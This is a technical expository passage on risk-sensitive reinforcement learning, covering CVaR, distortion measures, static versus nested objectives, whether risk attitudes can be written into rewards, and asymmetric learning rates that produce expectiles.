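where the weights φ(u) add up to 1 over the whole range. If the weights never rise from low quantiles to high ones, the agent is cautious or neutral. CVaR gives equal weight to every quantile up to α and none to the rest. The probability-weighting agent's p² rule is also a distortion measure, with φ(u) = 2(1 − u).

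| Measure | Setting | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | λ = 0.25 | 3 |
| Entropic | β = −0.61 | 3 |
| CVaR | α = ⅔ | 3 |
| Distortion | φ(u) = 2(1 − u) | 3 |

These agents value this gamble equally but value some other gambles differently. If the gamble paid 12 instead of 6 in the best third of cases, the CVaR agent would still value it at 3, because it ignores those cases, but the p² agent would value it at about 3.67.

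An agent that cares about risk needs a more detailed model of the world to plan with. Kastner and colleagues prove that a model can predict every average return correctly and still be useless for cautious planning. One such model would replace the gamble with a sure 4.

### One network, cautious or bold

The quantile agent described earlier stores a fixed list of quantiles. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network that takes a state and a number τ between 0 and 1 as inputs and estimates the τ-quantile of the return for each action. For the gamble, a well-trained network outputs 2 for any τ below ½ and 6 for any τ above it.

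To choose an action, the agent draws 32 values of τ at random and averages the network's outputs. Changing only the range of τ changes how the agent values the gamble. If it draws from the whole range, it values the gamble at about 4 and is risk-neutral. If it draws only from 0 to ⅔, it values the gamble at about 3, and if it draws only from 0 to ½, at 2. An agent that drew only from ½ to 1 would value the gamble at 6 and prefer it to a sure 5.

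Other distortions change each τ after it is drawn. Replacing τ with 1 − √(1 − τ) reproduces the p² agent exactly. The *Wang* distortion replaces τ with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A negative η makes the agent cautious and a positive η makes it bold. At η = −0.67, the gamble is again worth about 3.

Dabney and colleagues connect these measures with the economist Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory of choice. Yaari replaced the independence axiom, which is about mixing the probabilities of two prospects, with one about averaging their amounts quantile by quantile. An agent can therefore violate independence and still follow a consistent set of axioms for single choices.

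Switching between caution and boldness is less straightforward in longer tasks, because the return distribution for an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Dabney and colleagues used the distorted choice rule for those later actions too, so a network trained on a cautious setting predicts the returns of an agent that stays cautious. Switching to a bold setting after training changes the next choice, but that choice is still based on the returns predicted for an agent that acts cautiously afterwards.

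Dabney and colleagues tried several risk settings on six Atari games and scored each by average return. Cautious agents did much better than the risk-neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault*, though the most cautious, which used CVaR at 0.1, did somewhat worse on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. The risk-seeking agent never did better than the neutral one and did significantly worse on three games, although the researchers had expected risk-seeking to help it explore. A weighting that psychologists had fitted to human choices made almost no difference.

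A cautious agent can't beat a perfect risk-neutral agent on average return, so the neutral agent must not have found the best policy on those two games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which in many games leads to more points. If so, the designers would want caution here only as a means to a higher score, even though the agent's choice rule contains no such reasoning.

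### Measuring risk once or at every step

A *static* objective applies the risk measure once, to the total return from the start. A *nested*, or dynamic, objective applies it at every step. The calculation starts by scoring the last choice, then treats that score as a sure amount when scoring the choice before it, and so on back to the first choice. The two objectives give the same answer when the risk measure is the ordinary average, but they can differ when it is CVaR, as a small example shows.

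An agent tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent receives a reward of 20. If it lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 4 and an even chance of 2 or 8. The agent judges everything by the worst half of outcomes.

| Plan for tails | Possible totals | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 4 | 20 or 4, equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble | 20 (½), 8 (¼), 2 (¼) | 5 | 2 |

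Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is the whole tails branch. The agent averages within that branch, and the gamble between 2 and 8 averages 5, which is more than the sure 4, so it plans to gamble. After the coin lands tails, the 20 is no longer possible. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes is now the 2, so the agent takes the sure 4. It changes its choice even though its plan was for what to do after tails.

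The p² agent also reverses its preference. Before the toss, it scores gambling at 8.375 and the sure 4 at 8, but after tails it scores them at 3.5 and 4. The curved-utility agent prefers the sure 4 both before and after the toss. Heads adds the same amount to the expected utility of both plans, so, as the independence axiom requires, it can't affect which one is better.

A nested agent also avoids changing its mind. It works out in advance that it would take the sure 4 after tails, scores that branch at 4, and applies the worst-half rule to an even chance of 20 or 4. If tails comes up, it takes the 4 as planned. The drawback is that its score can be hard to relate to actual outcomes. If it were forced to gamble after tails, it would score the whole prospect at 2, although the worst half of the possible totals averages 5. Applying the worst-half rule twice leaves only the worst quarter of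 the totals.

*Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making* (Delage, 2025) describes the same trade-off in general: static objectives are easy to interpret but can make an agent contradict its plans, while nested ones avoid this but can be hard to interpret. Nested objectives also have a Bellman equation, so an agent can learn them with ordinary backups. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) reports an earlier proof that risk measures stay consistent over time only if they are built by repeating a static measure at each step.

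The entropic measure gives the same answer by either route if there is no discounting. With discounting, the agent has to change its risk setting, β, at every step, as *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains. If γ = 0.9, returns that start one step later count 0.9 times as much, so an agent that begins with β = −0.61 has to use −0.549 at the next step and −0.494 at the one after. If it kept β at −0.61 throughout, it could abandon its plans too.

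### Algorithms that miss their stated objective

The usual way to make a distributional agent risk-sensitive is a one-line code change that has it pick the action with the highest risk measure instead of the highest average, both when it acts and when it computes backups. In the coin example, this agent compares 4 with 2 at the tails state and picks the sure 4. After the backup, the coin toss leads to 20 or 4, which the agent scores at 4, and it never finds the available plan worth 5.

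*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proves that this method can miss both the static optimum and the nested one. The method misses the static optimum in a counterexample with the same structure as the coin toss, and misses the nested optimum in another. With numbers filled in, the second counterexample lets the agent take a sure 0.1 or make up to two attempts to win 1, each of which fails with probability 0.6. Both attempts fail 36% of the time, so the worst half of outcomes averages 0.28, and an agent using the method tries. A nested agent scores the second attempt at 0 because more than half of its outcomes are failures. The first attempt then also scores 0, so the nested agent takes the 0.1.

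The losses can be much larger. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent that judges by the worst tenth of outcomes makes two choices in a row. Each time, it can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise.

1. At the second choice, the worst tenth of the gamble is a loss of 10, so the agent accepts the loss of 5.
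2. At the first choice, it assumes it will lose 5 later. Gambling now would give 95 or −15, and the worst tenth is −15. Accepting the loss gives −10 in total, so it accepts.
3. Gambling both times would have given 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth of that averages (0.01 × −20 + 0.09 × 90) ÷ 0.1 = 79.

The agent accepts a sure loss of 10 even though another plan's worst tenth of outcomes averages a gain of 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, apparently by mistake, but the conclusion is the same.) Zhou and colleagues prove that, for distortion measures, the usual backup is guaranteed to reach the static optimum only when the measure is essentially the average.

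Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent that maximises average return while keeping the probability of a very low return under a limit. Their agent instead picks the action with the best weighted mixture of average return and a tail measure such as CVaR. They acknowledge that the mixture is not equivalent to their objective, but call it a step in the right direction. An agent that misses its objective can still perform well. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* mentions experiments in which such algorithms learned faster or got higher average returns, which fits what Dabney and colleagues saw on *Asterix* and *Assault*.

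### Proposed repairs

An agent that wants to maximise static CVaR has to remember something about its past. In the coin example, it needs to know after tails that it has missed a chance at 20. Lim and Malik use another formula for CVaR to work out what it should remember:

CVaR_α = max over s of { s − (1/α) E[max(s − G, 0)] }.

The best s is the α-quantile of the return. For the plan to gamble after tails, the ½-quantile is 8, because half the totals are 8 or less. The agent can then treat 8 as a target and try to minimize its average shortfall. After tails, the sure 4 falls short by 4. The gamble falls short by 6 or 0, an average of 3, so the agent gambles as planned. After each reward along the way, the agent subtracts that reward from the target and divides the result by γ to allow for discounting.

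Lim and Malik keep one return distribution for each state and action, and add this moving target when the agent acts. They prove that the right distributions let the agent follow the best policy if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state. Whether learning always reaches those distributions is an open question. Their method builds on one by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, which makes the target part of the state. Bäuerle and Ott's method is exact in principle but slow to learn, because the agent may need to repeat the same experience under many targets and gets no reward until the end. A 2026 distributional version also has sparse rewards, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026). In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues extend the approach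 to many other objectives by adding accumulated reward to the state.

Zhou and colleagues let the agent remember its whole history. Their Trajectory Q-Learning predicts the total return of an episode, including the reward already collected, and applies the risk measure to that total. They tested it in a grid where every step gives a reward of −2, some squares give 100 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise, and others always give 20. The usual algorithm learned to go to the squares that give 20. Lim and Malik's method did slightly better, and Trajectory Q-Learning found a route with a much higher CVaR. In a control task where a car has to climb a hill and driving fast risks a penalty, Trajectory Q-Learning did clearly better when the penalties were large and about the same when they were small. Zhou and colleagues proved that each round of improvement leaves the policy at least as good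 as before, but not that learning from arbitrary starting estimates will reach the best policy.

Another approach changes α as events unfold. After tails, the coin-tossing agent could raise α from ½ to 1, since the tails branch is the entire worst half of its original prospects. It would then average 2 and 8, get 5, and gamble. Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in 2015, and many others adopted it. Hau and colleagues show that it can fail no matter how finely the agent divides up the possible values of α. For a fixed plan, the static CVaR is the lowest score produced by any allowed way of spreading α over the branches. The algorithm lets the agent choose its best action separately for each way of spreading α. A real agent has to commit to one plan before it knows which spread gives the lowest score, so the algorithm's estimate can exceed the CVaR of every available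 plan. Hau and colleagues confirm that the method still works for evaluating a fixed plan, and that methods tracking accumulated reward don't have this flaw.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that, under this approach, no single policy that takes α as an input can be optimal for every starting level of risk. An engineer therefore can't use it to train one agent with an adjustable level of caution, at least if the agent is supposed to maximise static CVaR exactly.

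### Three kinds of caution over time

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways people and animals might plan with CVaR. A *fixed* agent applies the same α to whatever may still happen, as the usual algorithm does. A *precommitted* agent judges risk from the starting point and adjusts α later to keep to its original plan. A *nested* agent applies the same α to the scores of later steps. All three behave alike when α is 1, where they maximise the average, and when α is close to 0, where they maximise the worst case.

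In between, a nested agent can be extremely cautious. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the agent has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and about a one in ten thousand chance of losing 5, which happens only after a series of unlikely steps. With α = 0.1, a nested agent focuses on the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so the loss of 5 dominates every score back to the start. The agent therefore chooses a sure loss of 4 instead.

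They also simulated the three agents in a grid above a pit of lava. The agent starts at the top left. Leaving on the right gives 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling into the lava costs 15. Each move may send the agent down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so as moves to the left. With α = 0.18, the agents behaved as follows:

- The fixed agent set off for the goal on the right, but turned back and quit if it slipped to a lower row.
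- The precommitted agent headed for the goal from every square, even right above the lava.
- The nested agent quit at once.

The precommitted agent carries on from the bottom row to improve the average of its worst 18% of outcomes, not out of recklessness. Because it started at the top, the bottom row already falls within that 18%. An agent that *started* in the bottom row with the same α would head left. Gagne and Dayan write that the precommitted agent takes risks in the bottom row "for the sake of its former self". They computed its policy with Chow and colleagues' method, which Hau and colleagues later showed can go wrong, so the computed policy is better evidence of how such an agent might behave than of exactly what it should do.

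The simulations suggest a way to test which kind of planner a person resembles. A fixed planner should give up after bad luck, a precommitted planner should persist, and a nested planner should refuse to start. Gagne and Dayan also propose offering people insurance against slips before they start, to see whether the amount they would pay matches how they later behave.

Their human data can't yet distinguish between the fixed, precommitted and nested versions, which gave equivalent results. They reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-step task, in which a first choice leads to one of two further choices and then to a reward or nothing, and the chances of reward drift over 200 rounds. A model with CVaR explained the choices slightly better on average than a model with only averages. It was the better model for 40% of the participants, and many of those had an α below 0.2, which is substantial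 caution for such low stakes. In earlier models, this caution had appeared as slow learning or a habit of repeating choices, because a person who avoids uncertainty will stick with a familiar option even after it has started to do worse. However, the spread in the model represents a person's uncertainty about the chances of reward, which more experience would reduce, so these results may reflect a dislike of the unknown more than a dislike of gambles with known odds.

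### Does an agent that abandons its plans have one stable end?

The fixed agent in the coin example keeps the same rewards, α and rule throughout. Yet before the toss it would pay up to 1 to bind itself to gambling after tails, and after tails it would pay up to 2 to be released. If it doesn't anticipate the second payment, someone could charge it 0.9 for the binding and 1.9 for the release. It would then end up with 1.2 after tails, when it could have had 4 by paying for neither.

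If caution is one of this agent's ends, that end can't be to make the worst half of its *total* return as good as possible, because that would require it to gamble after tails. The agent could still have a stable end in the sense that, at every moment, it wants the worst half of what lies ahead to be as good as possible. But what lies ahead keeps changing, so the agent wants incompatible things at different times. Similarly, someone who always wants the next hour to be pleasant has a constant desire, but will often undo in the evening what they arranged in the morning.

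The changes of plan could instead come from how the agent pursues what it wants. Gagne and Dayan compare them with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person prefers a larger, later reward until a smaller one is close at hand. Someone who resolves to save and then spends the money may still want a comfortable old age. Similarly, the fixed agent may want reward throughout but deal with risk shortsightedly.

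The precommitted agent keeps to one ranking of plans, but that ranking depends on where it started. Two precommitted agents in the same square, with the same α and the same possible futures, may act differently because one started there and the other fell there. This makes sense if an agent cares about its total return over a whole life or task, but less sense if caution concerns what might happen next. For an animal, it also isn't obvious when the relevant task began.

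The nested agent also keeps to its plans, but it ranks prospects by more than their total returns. It gives a score of 2 to the coin toss followed by the gamble, but would give 5 to a single draw with the same chances of 20, 8 and 2. If that ranking expresses one of the agent's ends, then that end concerns how uncertainty unfolds over time as well as how much the agent finally gets.

So an agent may keep to its plans without having caution as an end, or abandon them and still have some stable ends. A change of plan does rule out one specific constant end, which is to make the worst part of the total return as good as possible. An agent that takes the 4 after tails isn't pursuing that end, even if its designer wrote down exactly that objective.

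## Can a risk attitude be written into the reward?

If an agent ultimately wants whatever its reward function specifies, a risk attitude can be part of what it wants only if some reward function expresses that attitude. Replacing a reward x with −1/x is enough to express risk aversion in a single choice, but not when rewards add up over many steps.

### A taste for even streams

A *concave* function flattens out as its input grows, as the square root does. Suppose an engineer who wants a cautious agent replaces every reward with its square root. The agent doesn't discount, and it can have either of two streams of food, both certain:

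| Stream | Total food | Sum of the square roots | Square root of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, then 4 | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2.83 |
| 9, then 0 | 9 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

The agent takes 4 and 4, giving up a unit of food, because the engineer has made it prefer even streams. This preference can't be risk aversion, because neither stream involves any chance. An agent averse only to risk in its total food would take the 9, since more food for certain is better however quickly its utility flattens out.

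She may not even have made the agent cautious. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets 4 at both steps or nothing at either, for a total of 8 or 0. In a second arrangement, the coin decides only whether a single payment of 4 comes first or second, so the total is always 4. The square roots of the payments add up to 2 on average in both arrangements, so the agent is indifferent between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 8. That gamble has four times the variance of the one between 2 and 6.

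### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a cleverer choice of rewards doesn't help in the standard discounted setting. Their theorem is about *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Suppose one such reward function has return G₁. The engineer wants a second one whose return G₂ is a concave, increasing function of G₁, so that an agent maximising the average of G₂ would be risk-averse about G₁.

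The theorem assumes that both reward functions use the same fixed discount factor γ, that γ is at least 0.5, and that the two returns rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order. It follows that

G₁ = bG₂ + a,

where b is positive. Changing the scale or the zero point of an agent's rewards doesn't affect its choices between gambles, so the new agent is exactly as risk-neutral as the old one. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markovian reward expresses an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the return, unless the original rewards were trivial.

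An example with γ = 0.5 shows why. The discounted weights of the steps are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2. If a bird gets 4 at every step, its return is 8. If it gets 6 once and then 2 at every later step, its return is 6 + 2 × 1, which is also 8. A new reward function r that preserves the ranking has to preserve this tie, so

2 × r(4) = r(6) + r(2).

The new reward for 4 must lie exactly halfway between the new rewards for 2 and 6, so the function that transforms the rewards can't be curved. Taking square roots, for example, breaks the tie between two rewards of 4 and the pair 2 and 6, because the first pair then totals 4 and the second about 3.86.

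The general proof finds enough ties of this kind to rule out every curve. A return depends only on the total discounted weight on each state-action pair. If γ is at least 0.5, a sequence containing only two such pairs can divide the weight between them in any proportion, depending on which steps go to which pair. When γ is exactly 0.5, this is the fact that every number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion. Sequences with the same G₁ must also have the same G₂, and so many sequences tie that the two returns can differ only in scale and zero point.

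Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first step at which two reward streams differ always decides which has the larger return. Lowering the 2 to 1.5 therefore changes no comparison, even though it does more than rescale the rewards. The limit hardly matters in practice, because designers typically set γ at 0.9 or higher.

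The assumption about *all* sequences matters more, since many of them may be impossible in a given environment. If only one path leads to each state, as in a tree, the theorem fails and rewards can express any transformation of the return. Each state then reveals everything that has happened, so the designer can take earlier rewards into account when setting each new one. Skalse and Abate object that the designer would need to know the environment in detail beforehand, and that the same rewards would produce different behaviour in other environments.

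### An exception that uses the discount

The theorem also assumes a fixed discount. Bowling and colleagues give five axioms for the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. Their axioms instead allow the discount to vary from one transition to the next, which permits one kind of risk aversion.

Suppose an agent's rewards are never negative, and it values an undiscounted total of G at 1 − (½)^G. This ranks gambles the same way as the entropic objective with β ≈ −0.69. The designer can write this risk attitude into the reward by replacing each reward x with 1 − (½)^x and multiplying everything that comes later by (½)^x. A stream of 1 and 1 is then worth ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and a stream of 2 and 0 is worth ¾ + ¼ × 0 = ¾, so the agent does not prefer evenly spread rewards. It is still cautious, because it values a sure 2 at ¾ and an even chance of 0 or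 4 at only 0.47.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that rewards alone may not capture an agent's preferences, even when those preferences ignore the past, and that the agent may also need a multiplier. Few other utilities can be expressed this simply. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* proves that in undiscounted tasks of limited length, dynamic programming, which finds good policies through repeated backups, can exactly optimise only linear and exponential utilities unless the state contains extra information. This limit holds even if the agent learns whole return distributions.

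In this exception, the agent's caution comes from the discount as much as from the reward. Each unit of food halves the importance of all later food, so an observer might easily say the agent is getting full.

### Adding accumulated reward to the state

For other curved utilities, the agent has to remember something about its history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four classical axioms are enough if rewards can depend on the whole history. The designer sets each step's reward to the change in the utility of the history so far, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. With square-root utility, original rewards of 9 and 0 become 3 and 0, while 4 and 4 become 2 and 0.83. The agent now correctly prefers 9 and 0.

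If utility depends only on the total, the agent doesn't need to remember its whole history, just how much it has collected. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this running amount the *stock*, and adding it to the state *stock augmentation*. The stock c changes as follows:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

Without discounting, the stock is the starting stock plus all rewards so far. With γ = 0.9, a stock of 9 becomes 10 at the next step if no reward arrives, because a reward of 9 one step earlier is worth as much as a new reward of 10. The designer chooses the starting stock, which can be negative. An agent that starts at −3 needs a total of 3 to reach zero.

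An animal's body may already compute reward this way. In a model by the neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin, an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces *drive*, the gap between the body's current and ideal state. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that their own construction yields the same reward. Suppose a bird is 6 units short of food and its drive is the square of the shortfall. A sure 4 cuts the drive from 36 to 4, for a reward of 32. The gamble cuts it to 16 or to 0, for an average reward of 28. The bird's state includes its hunger, and its reward function leads it to take the sure 4.

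Discounting limits which utilities a stock-based reward can express. The stock grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so the agent judges the same final outcomes on a larger and larger scale. Its utility must therefore rank gambles the same way at every scale. Square-root utility does this, but exponential utility doesn't, because multiplying all the stakes by ten makes an exponential agent far more reluctant to gamble. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that an agent might avoid this requirement by also tracking how much discounting has occurred so far. When a discounted task has no time limit, their result also requires that the utility never be infinitely steep, which rules out the square root because its slope is infinite at zero.

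### What distributional dynamic programming adds

Ávila Pires and colleagues also optimise such objectives without first turning them into rewards. Their method stores a return distribution for every combination of state, stock and action. To choose an action, it adds the current stock to each possible return and applies the objective to the result. It then backs up the distributions as usual.

They prove that this finds the best policy in tasks of limited length if the objective meets two conditions, and that neither is dispensable:

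- If one set of prospects is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the starting point.
- Shrinking all returns by the discount factor must not reverse a ranking.

Every expected utility meets the first condition, and the second is always met without discounting. The method can therefore optimise any expected utility, including the curved-utility agent's, in an undiscounted task of limited length.

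Discounted tasks that may go on forever need a further condition on the score. Suppose an agent wants only to make a positive total as likely as possible, and can either take a reward of 1 or wait. Waiting one more step doesn't lower that probability if the agent takes the reward eventually. An agent that chooses by looking one step ahead can therefore wait every time and end up with nothing. Ávila Pires and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a small change in the distribution never cause a disproportionately large change in the score. The error then shrinks at least in proportion to γ with each round of backups.

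The method can also handle at least one objective that is not an expected utility. This objective scores 1 if the starting stock plus the return is certain not to fall below zero, and 0 otherwise. With a starting stock of −3, the sure 4 scores 1 and the gamble scores 0. A gamble with only a one in a million chance of paying 2 would also score 0. The objective violates the independence axiom because, with a starting stock of 0, the agent prefers a sure 0 to a sure loss of 1 but is indifferent when both come with the same small chance of some other loss. No reward can express this ranking, even with the stock in the state, but distributional dynamic programming can optimise it in undiscounted tasks of limited length. For discounted tasks without a time limit, the method's guarantee covers only expected utilities, and whether it can optimise any other objective is an open question.

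An experiment tested the idea with a neural network agent that takes the stock as an extra input. In a small grid, one exit gave a reward of 1 with no risk. Another gave 3, but the agent had to cross a square that subtracted 2 half the time. The same trained network mostly chose the safe exit when set to optimize for a small worst fraction of outcomes, and chose the risky exit more often as that fraction increased. It occasionally collected nothing, because errors in its estimates made every action look equally good and it moved at random.

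In the video game *Pong*, the agent had to reach specific scores instead of high ones, in episodes of 25 seconds. For targets from −4 to 2, its average discounted score came within about 0.25 of the target, which for negative targets meant letting its opponent win points. For a target of 4, it averaged only 2.26, probably because it had seen too few episodes that went so well. Training depended on reusing each stretch of play with many different made-up stocks, as if the agent had arrived there having collected more or less reward.

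### Preferences that depend on what might have happened

Stock doesn't help the probability-weighting agent. In the earlier coin example, this agent plans to gamble after tails but takes the sure 4 once tails comes up. Its stock is then 0, the same as if nobody had tossed a coin. The 20 it would have received on heads changed its ranking, but stock records only what the agent has collected.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives. This is true of probability weighting but too broad, since an agent whose utility is a curved function of its total reward is risk-sensitive and still obeys independence. Instead, such an agent usually violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which limits how an earlier step can affect preferences about later ones.

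The two problems are easy to confuse in the case of a variance penalty. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1, but this requires remembering the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and say that a richer state removes it. A richer state does make the plan possible, but the penalty also violates the independence axiom. An agent that subtracts the variance from the average scores both a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 at 1. It scores a coin toss between those two options at only 0.75, which no reward function can reproduce, however much the agent remembers.

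| Attitude to the total return | Independence | Can a reward express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, no discounting | Obeyed | Yes, if the discount can vary |
| Square-root utility, no discounting | Obeyed | Yes, with the stock in the state |
| Variance penalty or p² weighting | Broken | No |
| No chance of falling below zero | Broken | No |
| CVaR | Broken | Not the whole ranking, but a reward can work once the designer has found the right starting stock |

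### Is the attitude not an end, or is the test wrong?

One response is to accept the test and conclude that any risk attitude that fails it is not part of what the agent ultimately wants. Bowling and colleagues allow for this. When they discuss evidence that people violate the classical axioms, they distinguish a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. The probability-weighting agent might simply want food, which a reward can express perfectly, but pursue it in a way that no reward can express.

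But the same test would disqualify many things that someone could want. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. A designer can write a reward for this in any one environment she knows well, but no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A Markovian reward also can't express the instruction to always go in the same direction, whichever direction that is. People can value being able to return home, whether or not they ever do, and it would be strange to say they can't want this for its own sake because it can't be written as a sum of rewards.

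The test is also too lenient if it requires only the right behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a reward of +1 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other will express any fixed policy that depends only on the current state. A designer could use this to make the bird take the sure 4. But the reward does not depend on food, so the bird would keep taking the 4 even if the gamble improved to 40 or 60. Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, that a reward should reproduce the ranking of all policies, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy and so the ranking of the others matters.

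Even the stricter test's result depends on how an engineer defines the agent's state. An agent that cares about the square root of its total food fails the test if its state omits how much it has eaten, and passes if the engineer adds that number. Its preferences about total food are the same in both cases, so whether its caution is an end should not depend on which variables the engineer included.

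The other response is that an agent's ends are not confined to its reward function. Abel and colleagues recommend being open to other ways of describing goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how the agent combines its rewards and which preferences result. Abel and Ho therefore class risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markovian rewards. They don't class distributional learning as more expressive, since an agent that averages its learned distributions has the same preferences as an ordinary one. If they are right, Skalse and Abate's theorem shows a limit of one notation for goals, and an agent can still have goals that this notation can't express.

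This is the better reading of the theorem, but it doesn't imply that risk attitudes are ends. If the rule for combining rewards is part of an agent's goal, then a risk-neutral agent's rule of averaging them is part of its goal too. But few people would say that a risk-neutral bird wants food and also wants high averages for their own sake. A rule can help determine what an agent prefers without being one of the things the agent cares about.

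Looking for risk attitudes in the reward function also tends to find the wrong ones. The curved utilities that a reward can express may have nothing to do with risk, as with Hansson's gambler. Probability weighting is much harder to explain without reference to risk, but no reward can express it.

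## Can a risk attitude come from the way values are learned?

The asymmetric learner chooses a sure 4 over an even chance of 2 or 6 only because of how it corrects its estimates. An agent with an ordinary learning rule can also end up avoiding gambles because it stops trying them.

### Why the estimate settles at 3

Suppose the learner moves its estimate V by a tenth of the error after a pleasant surprise and by three tenths after a disappointment. If V is between 2 and 6, a result of 6 raises it by 0.1 × (6 − V), and a result of 2 lowers it by 0.3 × (V − 2). The two results are equally likely, so V stops drifting when these moves are the same size:

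6 − V = 3(V − 2), which gives V = 3.

When the estimate is 4, a win adds 0.2 and a loss subtracts 0.6, so the estimate tends to fall. When it is 2.5, a win adds 0.35 and a loss subtracts 0.15, so it tends to rise. With fixed learning rates the estimate never settles, because even at 3 each result moves it by 0.3. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rates shrink at a suitable pace, the estimate converges with probability 1 for any bounded reward whose distribution stays the same from one try to the next.

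The number it converges to is an *expectile*, a generalised average that weights shortfalls and surpluses unequally. Write α⁺ and α⁻ for the learning rates after positive and negative errors, and let τ = α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻). The τ-expectile of G is the number e for which

τ E[max(G − e, 0)] = (1 − τ) E[max(e − G, 0)].

If τ is ½, the weights are equal and e is the ordinary average. The asymmetric learner has τ = ¼. For the running gamble, the formula gives ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3, so the learner values the gamble as a risk-neutral agent would if the bad result had a probability of ¾, though it never computes that probability. It also learns the sure 4 correctly, since a sure reward stops producing errors once the estimate is right. The estimate falls further below the average when the gamble's outcomes are further apart. For an even chance of 0 or 8, which also averages 4, it settles at 2.

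So 3 is exactly the ¼-expectile, though not the average. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues derive both kinds of estimate in the same way. The average minimizes the mean squared error, and an expectile minimizes it when errors in one direction are given more weight. Whether the asymmetric learner is making a mistake therefore depends on what its estimate is for.

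### Many learners, one distribution

A single expectile reveals little about how returns are spread, but a group of learners with different values of τ can reveal a lot. Here is where three of them settle:

| Option | τ = ¼ | τ = ½ | τ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| An even chance of 2 or 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Any amount from 2 to 6, all equally likely | 3.46 | 4 | 4.54 |

The middle learner assigns these options the same value, but the other two assign them different values. Each learner stores one number and corrects it with simple arithmetic. This is part of why neuroscientists took an interest when they found dopamine neurons that respond unequally to gains and losses. Expectiles are harder to interpret than quantiles because they don't correspond directly to probabilities. Recovering the distribution requires searching for one whose expectiles match the learners' estimates.

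As with any learned distribution, the agent's caution depends on how it uses the estimates. If it chooses by the middle estimate, the pessimistic learner's estimate of 3 is only part of the agent's description of the gamble.

### Unequal updates over many steps

Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier built a general method on unequal updates in 2002. Earlier methods made an agent risk-sensitive by applying an exponential utility to its return, which offered no obvious way to learn from experience without a model of the world. Mihatsch and Neuneier left the return alone and transformed the prediction errors. *A Competition of Critics in Human Decision-Making* writes a rule of this kind with one parameter, k, between −1 and 1:

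- after a positive error δ, add α(1 + k)δ to the estimate;
- after a negative error δ, add α(1 − k)δ.

At k = −0.5 the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, which gives the asymmetric learner's ratio of 1 to 3. Under this rule, the agent values the running gamble at 4 + 2k, which is 4 when k is 0. The value approaches the worst result as k approaches −1 and the best result as k approaches 1. Mihatsch and Neuneier proved that their versions of standard algorithms converge with probability 1 under the usual conditions.

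When an action has later consequences, the agent learns partly from its estimate for the next state, so it takes an expectile at every step, much as the nested agent applies its risk measure at every step. In the earlier coin example, heads pays 20, and tails leads to a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 2 or 8. With learning rates in a ratio of 1 to 3, the agent values that gamble at 3.5 and takes the 4. An agent that took the ¼-expectile of the total return from the start would plan to gamble after tails, because that plan has a value of 8.75, compared with 8 for taking the sure 4. Someone who adjusts the two learning rates therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how the agent treats risk over time.

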